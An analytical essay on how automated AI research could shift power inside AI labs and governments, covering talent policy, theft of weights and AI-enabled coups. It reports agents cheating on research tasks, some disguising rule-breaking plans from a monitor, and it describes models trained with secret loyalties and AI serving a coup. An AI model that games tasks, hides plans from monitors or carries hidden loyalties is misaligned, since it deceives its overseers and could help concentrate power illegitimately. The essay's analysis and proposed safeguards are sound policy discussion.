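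AI makes a researcher matter less only if it can do her particular job, and an overall speedup doesn't show whether it can. If AI multiplies everyone's work tenfold, a researcher who did a fifteenth of the important work still does a fifteenth. If the lab then progresses twice as fast, a three-month vacancy after she leaves loses it as much progress as a six-month vacancy did before.

### What agents can find and what they can judge

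Two other studies from August 2026 come closer to that question. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude agents ten measurable failures to fix in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

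The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on tests they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human's idea didn't improve the results. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

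Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not see how their ideas performed or revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also relied heavily on published techniques. According to Anthropic, 98 percent of their proposals on sycophancy used the same known approach. The study is good evidence that AI can search quickly through known methods when a computer can score each attempt, which is a large part of ordinary lab work.

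In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to raise the score of an early version of a stronger model, Opus 4.8, to 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet was working to improve the early version's score on that audit, so the small gap probably overstates Sonnet's success.

Deciding which research is worth doing is harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent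 for other researchers. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 was barely better than chance. No other model in the study did clearly better than chance.

But the 77 percent measures agreement, and nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues recruited people with between six months and four years of experience, so the researchers were not a tiny elite. Models may lack research judgment that hundreds of people have. Neither study tested the decisions behind a frontier training run.

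### If the expertise passes into the models

AI could make tacit knowledge easier to steal, which is hard now because the knowledge stays with people. AI Frontiers noted in 2025 that Google's engineers used an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. If a lab trains a research model on its code, failed experiments and internal discussions, some of what its staff learned from practice ends up in the weights. A spy who copied the weights would get some of that experience, whereas Klaus Fuchs could not pass on the bomb builders' practical experience along with the design.

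The recipient would still need chips, because frontier experiments take far more computing power than Chen's agents, which could test an idea on one chip in half an hour. Expertise would then belong to whoever controls both weights and compute, and a lab or country would lose less when a researcher left. The evidence for this is incomplete. The agents mostly improve published techniques, which does not show that they have a lab's unpublished knowledge.

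Governments in this position should spend more on protecting model weights and controlling chips, and less on competing for individual researchers. Vetting would focus on people who can copy a research model or use it without supervision. AI Frontiers suggests security clearances for key personnel. Requiring clearances would exclude many foreign researchers today, but losing them would do less damage if models could do their work.

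Agencies short of experts would also benefit, because a small team could use a research model to examine a lab's safety claims. The team should not rely only on that lab's own models.

### If human judgment becomes the bottleneck

The easier it is to run small experiments, the more it matters which changes a lab chooses to test at full scale. Suppose agents find 200 promising changes to a training method, and the lab has enough compute to try ten at full scale. A team that picks a real improvement half the time gets five, while a team that is right a tenth of the time gets one. More agents would lengthen the list without helping either team choose.

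Human attention may already limit safety research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. Their AI agents outperformed people on one open problem. If agents do more of the research but judgment stays scarce, the dozen or so people who make a lab's main training decisions will become more valuable, while many of the engineers who carry out those decisions will become less valuable.

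A government should then focus on keeping that small group. It could speed up their green cards, warn them personally about foreign approaches and ask labs to have at least two people who can make each critical decision. A nationality ban would do more harm than it does now, because AI labor could not replace the judgment of the people it excluded.

This scarcity may not last. Fable 5's score on TASTE rose from 48 to 60 percent when it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 69 percent on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. Labs could also train models on their records of which experiments staff chose and how those experiments turned out. Quick measures for a few hundred people therefore make sense, but a ten-year program to produce good judges of research might finish too late.

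### If executives need fewer employees

OpenAI's staff were able to force their board to back down in 2023 because the company could not run without them. The campaigns of 2026 also depended partly on executives' fear of losing people. AI workers would weaken that influence even if no executive wanted to escape it, because they are cheap and can work all night, and a lab that kept people in every step might fall behind one that did not. A company could also keep employing its researchers while giving them less and less of the important work.

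The people who remained would probably be senior research directors and executives, along with any officials who work closely with them. Fewer people would know about a dangerous decision, so fewer could object or warn the public. Three people are also easier to bribe, threaten or mislead than three hundred. Boards and regulators could also be left unaware of what is happening if AI systems under the executives' control write the logs and incident reports.

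AI might weaken researchers' threat to resign. As a rough illustration, suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and AI multiplies each one's work by ten. If 900 quit, the lab would slow to roughly its pace before AI instead of stopping, provided that the remaining 100 had all the necessary skills between them. It would still lose ground to competitors moving twice as fast, so the threat would keep much of its force while competitors were close behind, but a lab with a long lead could ignore it more easily.

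Automation would also help a government that wanted to take over a lab. Today it could seize the computers but would still need the researchers to cooperate. If AI did the research, the government might need only the computers and a few people to run them.

### From companies to coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a similar argument about whole countries in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. People who seize power illegally have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems can do those jobs, a small group may not need their cooperation. The group could be military officers, the leaders of an AI company, or a head of state and a few advisers.

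The report describes three ways this could happen. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone with access to training could give models a secret loyalty, which would spread as government and the armed forces adopted them. A few people at a lab could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Automated research makes this last danger worse, because it could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

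This assumes that AI will match people at the jobs a coup requires, that institutions will give it those jobs, and that laws and safeguards will not keep up. Davidson and his coauthors propose rules against using AI for a coup, and models that follow those rules even when a chief executive or a president orders otherwise. They want models audited for secret loyalties and security strict enough to stop insiders from tampering with them. They also want several institutions to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that nobody has a monopoly.

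The labs' current behavior is evidence that they are not about to cut their staff. Anthropic's staff has grown very fast since 2023, and METR found that AI was still mainly helping people do research. When each employee can accomplish more, a company may want more of them. But that could reverse once models can do whole jobs, and staff may lose leverage before they lose their positions.

Armies still rely on human soldiers and mechanics, and anyone attempting a coup would also need much of the public to obey. No lab has an obvious monopoly either, judging by the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released. These are good reasons to think an AI-enabled coup is unlikely soon, but the risk still deserves attention because safeguards would be hard to add once a leader had the means to block them.

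Employees are an imperfect check, since they own shares and can fall into groupthink. AI auditors might read every log and would have no careers to risk. But executives could change or switch off auditors they controlled, and AI systems are not always honest. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, including eight in which agents tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. People outside the executives' control would have to check the AI auditors.

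The safeguards also create problems. Wider access to powerful models makes theft and misuse easier, so only a few secure institutions should have it. President Trump's June memorandum forbids systems whose suppliers can prevent their use, and a military model that refuses unlawful orders looks like one. Congress could resolve this by writing the refusals into law, making them the government's limits rather than a company's.

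### Checks for the people at the top

Most personnel policy is designed to catch disloyal employees. If AI lets executives work with few employees, the policy should cover executives too. Labs could require several people from different departments to approve any change to a powerful internal model's training or instructions, including changes the chief executive requests. They could also monitor all use of any version without safeguards, and send copies of the logs to an outside body that the executives cannot dismiss. Protected channels for reporting danger would still help, but only while enough employees know what is happening.

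Officials could tell when this becomes urgent by asking each lab every six months how long its main training run could continue if half the research staff left, and which decisions the lab no longer lets people make. Evaluators inside the labs could check the answers. If the run could continue for only a week, staff would still have real power to refuse, but if it could continue for a year, outside checks would have to provide most of the restraint on the lab.
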